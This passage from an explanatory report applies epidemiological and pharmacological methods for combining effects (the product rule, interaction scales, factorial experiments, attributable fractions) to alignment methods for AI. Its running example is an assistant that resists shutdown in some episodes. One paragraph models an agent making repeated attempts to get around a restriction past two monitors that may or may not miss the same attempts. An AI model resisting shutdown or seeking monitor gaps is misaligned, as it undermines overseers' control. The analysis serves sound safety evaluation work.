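Trials have not settled which total is right. Livingston and colleagues cite a review of programmes that targeted several risk factors at once. In the two trials that counted new cases of dementia, the programmes reduced them by 6 percent, with a confidence interval from a 24 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The programmes changed the risk factors only partly and late in life, so the result doesn't refute a forecast about eliminating those factors.

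Communality weights have no sensible counterpart for methods that a developer applies to a whole model. They measure whether exposures occur in the same people, but every baseline episode lacks the same methods. A correlation between exposures also doesn't show whether the methods prevent the same cases, which is what the developer needs to know. Such correlations would matter if a company ran several products with different protections and the products that lacked one protection tended to lack another.

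### Mediation factors

The Global Burden of Disease project, which also has to combine many risk factors, corrects for causes that act through each other. *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019*, the project's main report on risk factors for that period, gives the example of fruit, which may protect people partly through its fibre. Counting low fruit intake and low fibre intake as separate risks would count the fibre twice. The problem is large for some diseases. For ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries starve the heart of blood, the fractions attributed to each risk factor sum to almost 270 percent, according to *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*.

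The project estimates a mediation factor for each pair, which is the share of one risk factor's effect that passes through the other. It uses studies that follow individuals over time and record several risk factors. *Low- and middle-income countries demonstrate rapid growth of type 2 diabetes* gives the formula, which multiplies each fraction by one minus each of its mediation factors and then applies the product rule. If an exposure has a fraction of 30 percent and half of its effect passes through blood pressure, it enters the product as 15 percent. If high blood pressure has a fraction of 40 percent, the joint fraction is 1 − 0.85 × 0.60, or 49 percent. Without the correction, it would be 58 percent.

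The correction assumes that removing the later cause completely blocks the part of the effect that passes through it, and that the remaining effects multiply. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (Ferguson and O'Connell, 2024) describes a more direct approach that needs data on individuals. The researcher draws a diagram of which variables affect which, fits a statistical model for each variable given its causes, and then simulates the population without the exposures. If the researcher sets smoking to zero, for example, the simulation recalculates everyone's blood pressure before calculating their risk of disease.

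In simulated stroke data, Ferguson and O'Connell found a fraction of 11.3 percent for smoking, 26.9 percent for high blood pressure and 37.5 percent for both. The product rule would have given 35.2 percent, which is slightly too low, even though smoking acts partly through blood pressure in their diagram. So we cannot predict whether the product rule will overestimate or underestimate the combined fraction just from knowing that one cause acts through another.

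Training methods could act through each other. Suppose again that method A removes stories about AI systems resisting shutdown, and that this works partly because the model then describes itself less often as something that ought to continue. This time, method B trains the model directly not to describe itself that way. If half of A's effect passes through this self-description, A enters the product as 25 percent instead of 50, and the joint fraction is 1 − 0.75 × 0.40, or 70 percent, which matches the measured result. The joint fraction would also be 70 percent if one-third of B's effect passed through something that A changes. To use a mediation factor for prediction, the developer would have to measure the intermediate property in the separate tests of A and B, before seeing the result for the pair.

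### A forecast for a heart pill

In *A strategy to reduce cardiovascular disease by more than 80%* (2003), Wald and Law proposed giving a daily tablet, the Polypill, to everyone over 55 and to younger people with cardiovascular disease. It would contain a statin to lower cholesterol, three blood-pressure drugs at half the usual dose, folic acid and aspirin. From earlier studies, they estimated that the statin would prevent 61 percent of ischaemic heart disease events, the blood-pressure drugs 46 percent, folic acid 16 percent and aspirin 32 percent. These figures sum to 155 percent. The product rule gives 1 − 0.39 × 0.54 × 0.84 × 0.68, or 88 percent, which was their forecast. They also forecast that the tablet would prevent 80 percent of strokes.

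The trials found much smaller reductions. *Effectiveness of polypill for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular diseases* (Roshandel, Khoshnia and colleagues, 2019) describes the PolyIran trial, which assigned villages in rural Iran, with 6,838 participants in total, to health education alone or with a pill containing aspirin, a statin and two blood-pressure drugs. Over five years, 8.8 percent of the people without the pill had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.9 percent of those offered it. The adjusted reduction was 34 percent.

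The TIPS-3 trial, which Yusuf, Joseph and colleagues published in 2021 as *Polypill with or without Aspirin in Persons without Cardiovascular Disease*, followed 5,713 people for an average of 4.6 years. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a placebo or a pill containing a statin and three blood-pressure drugs, and separately to aspirin or a placebo. The pill reduced cardiovascular events by 21 percent, and the pill with aspirin reduced them by 31 percent.

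Most of the shortfall can be explained without the drugs interfering with each other. Wald and Law expected the statin to lower LDL cholesterol by 70 milligrams per decilitre and the blood-pressure drugs to lower systolic pressure by about 20 millimetres of mercury. In TIPS-3, the differences between the pill and placebo groups were only about 19 and 5.8 in the same units. We can scale Wald and Law's separate estimates down to these smaller differences, assuming that each further unit of cholesterol or blood pressure changes the risk by the same proportion. The statin would then prevent 23 percent of heart disease events and the blood-pressure drugs 16 percent. The product rule combines these into 35 percent, and the same calculation for stroke gives 29 percent. TIPS-3 measured a broader mix of events, but its confidence interval for the pill's effect, from 0 to 37 percent, includes both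 figures.

Some of the separate estimates were also too high. Later trials of folic acid found little or no effect on heart disease, and trials of aspirin in people without cardiovascular disease found reductions much smaller than 32 percent. Leaving out folic acid would have lowered the forecast only to 86 percent.

Poor adherence weakens a combined pill because anyone who stops taking it loses every ingredient at once, so the same people go without all of the drugs. If 40 percent of a group never took the pill and it prevented 88 percent of events in the rest, events across the whole group would fall by 53 percent, assuming equal risks. In PolyIran, people who took at least 70 percent of their pills had 57 percent fewer events than the group without the pill. This comparison probably exaggerates the pill's effect, because people who take their pills reliably tend to look after their health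 in other ways too.

To test the product rule, researchers have to measure the separate and combined effects in the same trial. *Blood-Pressure and Cholesterol Lowering in Persons without Cardiovascular Disease* (Yusuf, Lonn and colleagues, 2016) reports HOPE-3, another trial of people without cardiovascular disease, which did this for a statin and a pair of blood-pressure drugs in 12,705 people. The statin reduced events by 24 percent and the blood-pressure drugs by 7 percent, so the product rule predicts a combined reduction of 29 percent. People who received both had 29 percent fewer events than those who received neither. In TIPS-3, the pill reduced events by 21 percent and aspirin by 14 percent, so the rule predicts 32 percent, and the measured reduction was 31 percent. The aspirin figure covers a slightly narrower set of events, and neither trial is large enough to rule out a moderate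 interaction. Still, these results give no reason to blame the failed forecast on multiplying the separate effects.

### Water, sanitation, handwashing and nutrition

The WASH Benefits trials tested combinations of measures against childhood diarrhoea and poor growth. In Bangladesh, Luby, Rahman and colleagues enrolled 5,551 pregnant women in 720 small clusters and followed their children for two years (*Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea and child growth in rural Bangladesh*, 2018). Some clusters received chlorine for their drinking water, some better latrines, some handwashing stations, and some food supplements with advice on feeding. One group received the first three together, another received all four, and a control group received none.

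In the control group, caregivers reported diarrhoea in the past week for 5.7 percent of the children. The rate was 4.9 percent with water treatment alone and 3.5 percent with sanitation, handwashing or nutrition alone. It was 3.9 percent with water treatment, sanitation and handwashing combined, and 3.5 percent when nutrition was added. The product rule predicts about 1.9 percent for the three combined and 1.2 percent for all four.

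| Trial | Separate reductions | Product rule | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOPE-3: statin, blood-pressure drugs | 24%, 7% | 29% | 29% |
| TIPS-3: polypill, aspirin | 21%, 14% | 32% | 31% |
| Bangladesh: water, sanitation, handwashing | 11%, 39%, 40% | 67% | 31% |
| Bangladesh: the same three and nutrition | 11%, 39%, 40%, 36% | 79% | 38% |

The gap in Bangladesh is probably not due to chance. The difference between the predicted and measured effects of the first three interventions is more than twice its standard error, according to a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals. Poor uptake is also an unlikely explanation, since Luby and colleagues report that uptake was high.

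A more plausible explanation is that the interventions blocked the same infections. Germs from faeces reach a child's mouth through hands, water, food and soil. An infection may need several steps along one route, such as a contaminated yard and then unwashed hands, so blocking any one of them prevents it. The remaining infections may have come by routes that none of the interventions affected, for example from animals. These would be a hard core of the kind described above, and would explain why four of the five groups with a clear reduction ended at the same 3.5 percent.

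Biased reporting could produce the same pattern. The families knew what they had received, and caregivers who received any help may have reported a little less diarrhoea out of politeness. That would lower the reported rate by a similar amount in every group that got help, however many interventions it received. Luby and colleagues checked for this by also asking about bruises and scrapes, which the interventions should not affect, and found no such difference. The measurements of children's length don't depend on what caregivers say, and they also showed that children who received all four interventions grew no better than those who received only nutrition.

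The parallel trial in Kenya is a weak test of the product rule. Null, Stewart and colleagues found no reduction in diarrhoea from any intervention, alone or combined (*Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea and child growth in rural Kenya*, 2018). This agrees with the rule, which predicts no combined effect from methods that have no separate effects, but the same result would follow if the interventions simply hadn't worked there.

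### Why tuberculosis needs several drugs

Tuberculosis treatments that achieve little alone can work very well together. *Streptomycin treatment of pulmonary tuberculosis* (1948) reports a trial by Britain's Medical Research Council of the first antibiotic effective against the disease. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients who received streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest. But the bacteria in many of the treated patients became resistant, and within five years more than half of each group had died.

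The Council then tested streptomycin with para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS), a weaker drug, and published the results in 1950. Streptomycin-resistant bacteria appeared in about two-thirds of the patients on streptomycin alone and in about one-tenth of those who also took PAS. Doctors have treated tuberculosis with drug combinations ever since.

A calculation with round numbers shows why. Suppose a patient's lungs contain a billion bacteria. One in a million resists the first drug, one in 100 million resists the second, and the two kinds of resistance are independent. Each drug kills every bacterium that doesn't resist it, so the first drug alone leaves about 1,000 bacteria and the second alone leaves about ten. In either case the survivors multiply and the patient relapses, so each drug's preventable fraction, counted in patients, is close to zero. Only one bacterium in 100 trillion resists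 both drugs, so together they would fail in about one patient in 100,000.

The product rule is exact for the bacteria in this example, because the shares that survive each drug multiply. It fails for patients. Each drug alone prevents relapse in close to zero percent of them, and the rule gives a figure close to zero for the combination too, but the actual figure is almost 100 percent. The rule fails here because a single surviving bacterium is enough for a relapse, so neither drug prevents many relapses until the expected number of survivors is well below one.

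Real treatment is slower and less certain because some bacteria lie dormant, drugs reach some parts of the lung poorly, and patients stop taking them. The advantage also depends on resistance to the two drugs arising independently. If a patient catches a strain that already resists the first drug, only the second drug works against it, and the bacteria can then become resistant to that one too.

An AI agent that can try again after a failed attempt poses a similar problem. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts to get around a restriction during a long task, and one success is enough to cause harm. Two different monitors each stop 99 percent of attempts, but either one alone would let at least one attempt through in almost every task. If they fail independently, using both lets only one attempt in 10,000 through, and in about 90 percent of tasks no attempt succeeds. Neither monitor would have seemed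 worth having if each had been tested alone and judged by the share of tasks with no successful attempt. But if both monitors miss the same attempts, adding the second doesn't help.

### Choosing a prediction for an untested pair

An assessor who has only separate results for two alignment methods should therefore ask what kind of cases remain after the first method. In the heart trials, the people who still had events on a statin seem to have responded to blood-pressure drugs about as well as anyone else. Risk rises gradually with both cholesterol and blood pressure, so people who have lowered one can still benefit from lowering the other. The product rule would be a reasonable first guess for two alignment methods that change different things in this way.

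The product rule is likely to predict too low a rate when both methods work by similar means or learn from similar examples, since the same unfamiliar situations could then defeat both. The developer can get some warning of this before training a model with both methods by sorting the test scenarios by type, calculating each method's fraction within each type, applying the product rule to each type separately and adding up the remaining cases. Suppose the 100 hard-core cases in the running example all came from tasks lasting several days, where neither A nor B had any effect. Applying the rule separately to those tasks and to the rest would have predicted the correct rate of 12 percent instead of 8. If the types don't reflect what makes cases hard, and the hard cases are scattered across all of them, the prediction will still be too low.

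The product rule can underestimate the combined benefit when one success among many attempts is enough to cause the harm, as in the monitor example. It can also do so when either of two causes is enough to produce the behaviour, because a method that addresses only one cause then shows little benefit. In these cases, it would be a mistake to drop both methods just because neither worked alone. When a task allows many attempts, the developer can apply the product rule to single attempts and then calculate how often a whole task would fail, provided the tests record every attempt and not only the final outcome.

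## Measuring interaction between methods

With both A and B in place, the assistant protects itself in 12 percent of episodes. Whether this counts as an interaction depends on the rate we would expect if there were none. There are several reasonable ways to calculate that rate, so two people with the same measurements can disagree about whether the methods interact.

### Three scales for the same four rates

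On the additive scale, two methods do not interact if the percentage points they remove add up. A removes 20 points and B removes 24, so the expected rate is 40 − 20 − 24, or −4 percent. The measured rate is 16 points higher. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, define the additive contrast as the rate with both factors, minus the rate with each one alone, plus the rate with neither:

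12 − 20 − 16 + 40 = 16 percentage points

Additivity would require a rate of −4 percent, which is impossible, so the pair was certain to show some redundancy on the additive scale. Even if A and B together had removed every case, the additive contrast would have been 4 points. The contrast must be positive whenever two preventable fractions sum to more than 100 percent, so a positive contrast is poor evidence that two strong methods interfere with each other.

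The ratio scale compares rates by division, so the expected rate is the 8 percent that the product rule gives. The ratio contrast divides the measured rate by this expected rate, which is the same as

(12 × 40) / (20 × 16) = 1.5

Some researchers instead use odds, which are the rate divided by one minus the rate. The odds of self-preservation are 0.667 at baseline, 0.25 with A and 0.190 with B. If the effects on the odds multiplied, the odds with both methods would be 0.25 × 0.190 / 0.667, or 0.071, which is a rate of 6.7 percent. The measured odds are 1.9 times as high. Odds are popular mainly because logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses them and never predicts a rate below zero or above 100 percent. When a behaviour is rare, its odds and rate are almost equal, so the two scales give nearly the same result.

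If A and B each have an effect when applied alone, they will interact on at least one of the additive and ratio scales. Let r be the rate with neither method, and let a and b be the rates with A alone and with B alone. Without interaction, the rate for the pair would be a + b − r on the additive scale and ab/r on the ratio scale. These are equal only if (r − a)(r − b) = 0, which means that at least one method has no effect alone. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that reporting an interaction without specifying the scale means little, because any two factors that both have an effect will interact on some scale.

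An interaction can even be positive on one of the two scales and negative on the other. VanderWeele and Knol give data on lung cancer in which the risk per 1,000 people is 1.1 with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 6.7 with asbestos alone, 9.5 with smoking alone and 45 with both. Adding the extra risks predicts 15.1 for people with both, so the two exposures look strongly synergistic. Multiplying the relative risks predicts about 58, so the combined effect looks smaller than expected.

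### Two missing safeguards

Epidemiologists often have only relative risks to work with. They can still detect an additive interaction by calculating the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI:

RERI = RR(both exposures) − RR(first only) − RR(second only) + 1

To use the RERI here, we can treat the lack of a method as the exposure, as in Levin's formula. The reference is the assistant with both methods, whose rate is 12 percent. The relative risk is 16/12, or 1.33, without A, 20/12, or 1.67, without B, and 40/12, or 3.33, without either. The RERI is 3.33 − 1.33 − 1.67 + 1, or 1.33. Multiplying a RERI by the background risk turns it into an absolute risk, as *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* explains. Here, 1.33 × 12 gives the same 16 points as before.

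Redundancy between two safeguards is the same quantity as synergy between their removals. Starting from the full set, dropping A adds 4 points to the rate and dropping B adds 8, but dropping both adds 28, 16 more than the sum. Starting from nothing, adding A removes 20 points and adding B removes 24, but adding both removes only 28, 16 less than the sum. Redundancy makes a second method seem to add little, but it means the assistant stays fairly safe if one method stops working.

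With other indices, the choice of reference can reverse the conclusion. The synergy index divides the excess relative risk from both exposures by the sum of the separate excesses, and a value above 1 normally indicates synergy. With both methods as the reference, the index is 2.33 / (0.33 + 0.67), or 2.33. With the baseline as the reference, the relative risks are 0.5 and 0.4 for the separate methods and 0.3 for both together. The synergy index is then −0.7/−1.1, or 0.64, which would normally indicate a negative interaction, but the RERI is 0.4, indicating a positive one. VanderWeele and Knol recommend choosing the reference so that neither factor is protective, and *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* gives the same warning for three or more factors.

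The size of a RERI also depends on the rate in the reference group. In another of VanderWeele and Knol's examples, the additive contrast is 2 percentage points for both men and women, but the RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women because the women's background risk is half the men's. An assessor comparing two AI systems should therefore convert their RERIs to percentage points.

The additive contrast can also be read as a count of cases. If the methods never cause new failures, it equals the number of cases that either method would prevent on its own minus the number that only both together would prevent. In the earlier table, the first group made up 40 + s percent of the baseline cases and the second made up s percent, where s was unknown. Whatever s is, the difference is 40 percent of the 400 baseline cases per 1,000 episodes, which is 160 cases, or 16 percentage points. A contrast of zero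 could mean that the two methods prevent entirely separate cases, or that the two groups are the same size and cancel out.

### What pharmacologists mean by synergy

Pharmacologists have several standards for deciding whether two drugs work better together than expected. The least demanding, the highest single agent, requires only that the combination outperform the better drug alone. B alone leaves a rate of 16 percent and the pair leaves 12 percent, so A and B meet this standard. Foucquier and Guedj (2015), in *Analysis of drug combinations*, note that meeting it provides very limited evidence of synergy. But it is the right comparison for a developer who already uses B and wants to know whether adding A would help.

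The product rule is the same as Bliss independence as defined in *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy*, so a pharmacologist would call the result for A and B Bliss antagonism.

| Standard for no interaction | Expected rate with A and B | Measured rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single agent | 16% | 12% | Better than expected |
| Ratio scale (Bliss, product rule) | 8% | 12% | Redundancy |
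| Odds scale | 6.7% | 12% | Redundancy |
| Additive scale | −4% | 12% | Redundancy |

Loewe additivity works with doses instead of effects. Suppose that doses a and b of two drugs together have an effect that would take a dose A* of the first drug alone or B* of the second alone. The drugs do not interact if

a/A* + b/B* = 1

A sum below 1 indicates synergy, because the combination needs less of the drugs than expected. This rule is based on the idea that a drug cannot interact with itself. In an example from Foucquier and Guedj, a dose of 4 produces 25 percent of the possible effect and a dose of 8 produces 91 percent. If someone gives a dose of 4 from each of two bottles of this drug, the effect is therefore 91 percent. Bliss independence predicts about 44 percent, so the drug appears synergistic with itself. Loewe's sum is 4/8 + 4/8, or 1, which correctly indicates no interaction. The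 error is reversed when the effect grows only slowly with the dose. In simulations of such drugs, *A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations* found that Bliss independence would judge a Loewe-additive combination antagonistic.

Training methods can have doses too, such as the number of training examples. Suppose a developer splits 20,000 example conversations into two halves and treats them as two methods. Each half alone removes 50 percent of cases, and the full set removes 60 percent. The product rule predicts 75 percent, so the shortfall indicates redundancy. The developer gets less from the second 10,000 conversations than from the first. That is a reason not to multiply the two effects, but it does not show that one half interferes with the other.

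Bliss and Loewe can also give opposite answers for A and B. Suppose A uses 10,000 training documents and B uses 10,000 example conversations, and reaching a rate of 12 percent would take 40,000 documents with A alone or 20,000 conversations with B alone. Loewe's sum is 10/40 + 10/20 = 0.75, which indicates synergy. A developer could therefore say that combining the methods saves training data, even though the combined rate is higher than the product rule predicts.

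Loewe additivity has the disadvantage of requiring measurements of each drug's effect at many doses, while the other standards need only three or four measurements in total. Foucquier and Guedj cite the view that testing a drug at fewer than three doses is unlikely to be enough to demonstrate synergy. Each additional dose of a training method means training another model, and some methods, such as a standing instruction to be honest, have no obvious dose.

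In 1992, researchers at a conference in Saariselkä, Finland, agreed that nobody should claim synergy without naming the standard, as in "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe synergy". Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, argue that naming the standard isn't enough, because researchers tend to choose the one with the lowest expected effect, which makes synergy easier to find. They propose calling a combination strongly synergistic only if it exceeds both the Bliss and the Loewe expectation, and weakly synergistic if it exceeds only one. With the invented doses above, A and B would be weakly synergistic. *Preventing Preterm Birth*, a 2025 review of drug combinations, reports that there is still no universally accepted guideline for judging synergy. Developers of AI systems could avoid some of this trouble by choosing their standard before they see the results.

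### Percentage points or ratios

The case for the additive scale is strong when an assessor wants to know the expected harm, because harm depends on the number of cases and the additive contrast measures the difference in cases. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 upgrades a year, each percentage point of self-preservation costs $5,000 a year. A alone saves $100,000 and B alone saves $120,000, but together they save only $140,000. This is $80,000 less than the sum of their separate savings, which matches the additive contrast of 16 points at $5,000 each. An assessor can't convert the ratio contrast of 1.5 into money without knowing the rates.

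Ratios can also mislead about where to use a limited resource. VanderWeele and Knol describe a drug that raises the cure rate from 2 to 5 percent in one group of patients and from 4 to 9 percent in another. The ratio is larger in the first group (2.5 versus 2.25), but 100 doses would cure three more people in the first group and five more in the second, so the second group should get them. In the lung cancer data, asbestos multiplies the risk by 6.1 for non-smokers and by 4.7 for smokers, yet removing it would prevent about 6 cases per 1,000 non-smokers and 36 per 1,000 smokers. Thompson and Zhao (2020), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*, quote a 2007 reporting guideline that described a consensus in favour of the additive scale for public health and clinical decisions.

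The argument for ratios is that they may carry over better from one setting to another. An assessor rarely has measurements from the setting that matters. If the baseline rate in real use is 4 percent, the additive contrast there cannot be 16 points. If each combination of methods leaves the same fraction of baseline cases as it did in the tests, the four rates become 4, 2, 1.6 and 1.2 percent. The ratio contrast is still 1.5, but the additive contrast falls to 1.6 points.

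Some evidence for this comes from medicine. VanderWeele and Knol cite an analysis of 125 meta-analyses, each pooling several studies of the same question. In 47 percent of them, results expressed as risk differences varied between studies by more than chance would explain. With odds ratios, the figure was 35 percent. VanderWeele and Knol caution that the gap could partly reflect a difference in statistical power between the scales.

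The results from Tice and colleagues suggest the same thing, though they concern only one method. On their main questions, the method reduced the rate of misaligned choices by 36 points, or 80 percent. On the separate questions, an 80 percent reduction would leave a rate of 8 percent and a 36-point reduction would leave 4 percent. The measured rate was 6 percent. With ordinary post-training, the two predictions are 6.8 and −2 percent, and the measured rate was 9 percent, so the prediction from the percentage reduction was much closer. We don't know whether interactions between alignment methods transfer in the same way.

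An assessor can use both scales by carrying the fractions over to the new setting and then calculating the number of cases there. This requires the rates for all four conditions, which researchers often don't report. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies, of which 61 percent examined interaction but only one reported it on the additive scale. *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* (Knol and VanderWeele, 2012) provides templates for reporting enough information to use both scales.

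### Testing combinations

To estimate an interaction between A and B, a developer has to measure the rate with neither method, with each alone and with both. This is a two-by-two factorial experiment. Testing each method separately doesn't show how they interact, and comparing only the baseline with the combination doesn't show how much each method contributed.

Factorial experiments also need fewer observations than separate experiments, because every observation helps to measure every method. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial of seven components of a treatment for depression. The trial needed 632 participants to detect a small effect of each component, while seven separate experiments of that size would need 4,424.

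The main effect of a method in such an experiment is its average effect over all the conditions tested, which may differ from its effect alone. A removes 20 points without B and 4 points with it, so its main effect is 12 points, while B's is 16 points. Statisticians often calculate the interaction as an average too. The rate averages 26 percent over the conditions with neither or both methods and 18 percent over the conditions with only one, which gives an interaction of 8 points. This is half the additive contrast, so readers have to check which version a study reports.

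Each added method doubles the number of combinations, so five methods have 32 and ten have 1,024. A fractional factorial experiment tests only a balanced selection of these, so it cannot tell certain effects apart, a problem statisticians call aliasing.

Suppose the developer adds a method C that has no effect, and tests only four of the eight combinations of A, B and C. The rate is 20 percent with A alone, 16 percent with B alone, 40 percent with C alone and 12 percent with all three. The two conditions with C average 26 percent and the two without it average 18 percent, so C appears to raise the rate by 8 points. This difference is actually the interaction between A and B. In these four combinations, C is present exactly when A and B are both present or both absent, so the developer cannot distinguish C's effect from that interaction.

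With more methods, the designer can alias main effects and pairwise interactions only with interactions among three or more methods. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* describes a trial that tested 16 of the 32 combinations of five components. Each main effect is aliased with a four-way interaction, and each pairwise interaction with a three-way one. The researchers accepted this because they had no reason to expect large three-way or four-way interactions. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features of audit*, which tested 32 of 64 combinations, relied on the same assumption, known as sparsity of effects.

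This assumption could fail badly for alignment methods. Suppose five methods all prevent the same cases, so any one of them reduces the rate from 40 to 20 percent and adding more makes no difference. If a developer tests only the 16 combinations with an odd number of methods switched on, every combination includes at least one method, so every rate is 20 percent. The developer could then conclude that none of the methods does anything. The other 16 combinations include the baseline, but each method's main effect across them is still only 2.5 points. A developer who expects a lot of overlap should therefore always test the baseline, and each method alone if possible.

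### Five changes to a small language model

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used a fractional factorial experiment to test five changes to the design and training of a small language model. The experiment measured how well the model predicts text, not how well it is aligned, but it shows how to run such an experiment on language models and what can go wrong.

One change splits most of the model's layers into many small "expert" networks, only a few of which process each piece of text. Another updates the model's weights with a training algorithm called Muon. A third, the hybrid, replaces six of the eight attention layers, which let the model look back at earlier text, with layers that keep a running memory. A fourth adds extra normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the model, and a fifth adds a gate that can weaken the output of the attention layers.

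Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 combinations, those with one, three or five of the changes, each with two seeds. Each of the 32 runs used about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. Sengupta then measured the loss on 10.5 million tokens that the model had not seen in training. Loss is measured in nats and is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Because loss is a logarithm, effects that add on the loss scale multiply on the probability scale, so the choice of scale matters here too.

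On average, the experts reduced the loss by 0.098 nats, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and the extra normalisation by 0.019. The gate made almost no difference. The main effects differed by at most 0.004 nats between the two seeds, and using all five changes together gave the lowest loss of the 16 combinations with both seeds.

Six of the ten pairwise interactions were larger than the margin of error of 0.0043 nats. Sengupta describes them as small and concludes that the gains mostly combine. They are small compared with the largest gains, but some of them change the value of an individual method considerably. The table converts three of the reported averages into the benefit of one change without and with another, assuming that interactions among three or more changes are negligible:

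| Change | Combined with | Reduction in loss without it (thousandths of a nat) | Reduction in loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Hybrid | 62.8 | 38.4 |
| Muon | Gate | 62.2 | 39.0 |
| Extra normalisation | Experts | 8.3 | 30.5 |

Muon loses almost two-fifths of its benefit when the model also has the hybrid layers. Extra normalisation helps more than three times as much with the experts as without them, so a developer who tested it alone might have dropped it.

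The design aliases each of these pairwise interactions with a three-way interaction, and another result suggests that higher-order interactions are not negligible. Sengupta also trained the model with none of the changes, using one seed. Compared with that run, adding only the gate reduced the loss by 0.019 nats, whereas the gate's main effect and pairwise interactions at that seed predict an increase of about 0.001. The gap is nearly four times the standard error implied by Sengupta's noise estimate. It could still be due to chance or to an underestimate of the noise, but the simplest explanation is that three or more of the changes partly replace one another. Testing the 16 missing combinations would show which.

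The experiment also shows why repeated training runs matter. With only one seed, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming that most were close to zero. This gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 nats between runs, and only the three largest main effects could be distinguished from noise. The repeated runs gave a standard deviation of 0.0036, which was low enough to also detect several interactions and the benefit of extra normalisation. But two seeds give little information about how much any one combination varies between runs. The models were also tiny by current standards, with about 51 million active parameters, so the sizes of these interactions may not carry over to large models.

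### How much data an interaction needs

Suppose a developer divides N training runs equally among the four conditions of a two-by-two experiment, and the results vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ. The main effect of A compares the average of half the runs with the average of the other half, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The additive contrast combines four averages, each based on a quarter of the runs, so its standard error is 4σ/√N. Because this error is twice as large, measuring the contrast as precisely as the main effect takes four times as many runs.

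Interactions are also often smaller than main effects. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman assumes they are half as large. Detecting an effect half as large takes another four times as much data, which gives the factor of 16. According to a table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, a trial needs 664 participants to detect an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations but 10,624 to detect one of 0.15.

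The factor of 16 does not apply to every interaction. In the running example, the additive contrast of 16 points is larger than A's main effect of 12, so detecting it would take only a little over twice as much data as detecting the main effect. Showing that the product rule fails is much harder, because the expected 8 percent and the measured 12 percent are only 4 points apart.

Testing each model on more episodes helps only up to a point. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that this holds in all four conditions. If the developer happened to measure exactly the rates in the running example, the approximate 95 percent confidence intervals would be:

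| Training runs per condition | Episodes per run | Additive contrast (points) | Ratio contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 to 29 | 0.7 to 3.2 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 4 to 28 | 0.7 to 3.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 to 22 | 1.1 to 2.1 |

With one run per condition, even 100,000 episodes cannot rule out a ratio contrast of 1, the value at which the product rule holds. Ten runs of 100 episodes each can rule it out, with the same total number of episodes as in the first row. Similarly, results in Sengupta's experiment still differed between seeds even though every model was tested on more than 10 million tokens.

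Using the same seeds in all four conditions may reduce the number of runs needed. If a seed raises the rate by the same number of points in every condition, the increase cancels out of the additive contrast. The developer would still need several seeds to find out whether this happens.

Low rates make interactions even harder to detect. With the rates in the running example, a developer would need about 860 episodes per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a ratio contrast of 1.5, even if training runs did not vary. If all four rates were a tenth as high, the developer would need about 10,400 episodes per condition, and if they were a hundredth as high, about 105,000.

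When both methods are very effective, their interaction can be hard to detect. Suppose A and B each reduce a baseline rate of 40 percent to 1 percent. The product rule predicts 0.025 percent for the pair, or one case in 4,000 episodes. If the developer tests the pair on 1,000 episodes and sees no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, which is 12 times the prediction. The additive contrast doesn't help, because it is about 38 points at either rate. The developer could use harder scenarios where all the rates are higher, but would then have to assume that the methods interact in the same way in ordinary use.

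## Dividing the credit among combined methods

Methods A and B together lower the rate of self-preservation from 40 to 12 percent, a drop of 28 percentage points. A developer may want to know how much of this drop is due to A, to decide whether A is worth using or to report what each method achieved. But A lowers the rate by 20 points in a model that has neither method and by only 4 points in a model that already has B, so its contribution depends on whether B has already been applied.

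### Sequential fractions

A method's sequential fraction is the extra share of baseline cases it removes once certain other methods are in place. Eide and Gefeller introduced the idea in 1995 for causes of disease. Mason and Tu repeat one of their examples in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (2008). In that example, smoking accounted for 41.2 percent of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2 percent. If smoking is removed first, the sequential fraction of dust is therefore 10 percent.

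For A and B, there are two possible orders:

| Order | Points removed by A | Points removed by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| B, then A | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Average | 12 | 16 | 28 |

Dividing the points by the baseline rate of 40 percent gives the sequential fractions. A's fraction is 50 percent if A comes first and 10 percent if it comes second.

The total is the same in both orders because each method starts from the rate the previous one left. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020) point out in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* that this holds for any number of risk factors, because the definition compares populations in which the factors never existed. For alignment methods, it holds only if the order in which the developer applies them doesn't affect the finished model's rate.

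With more factors, the order can matter a great deal. Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, studied heart disease in 2,217 Americans aged 40 or over. They calculated how many cases would remain if they removed seven risk factors one at a time. Being 60 or older accounted for 54 percent of cases when removed first and 13 percent when removed last. Smoking accounted for 4 percent in the first order and 21 percent in the second. In both orders, the seven factors together accounted for 90 percent.

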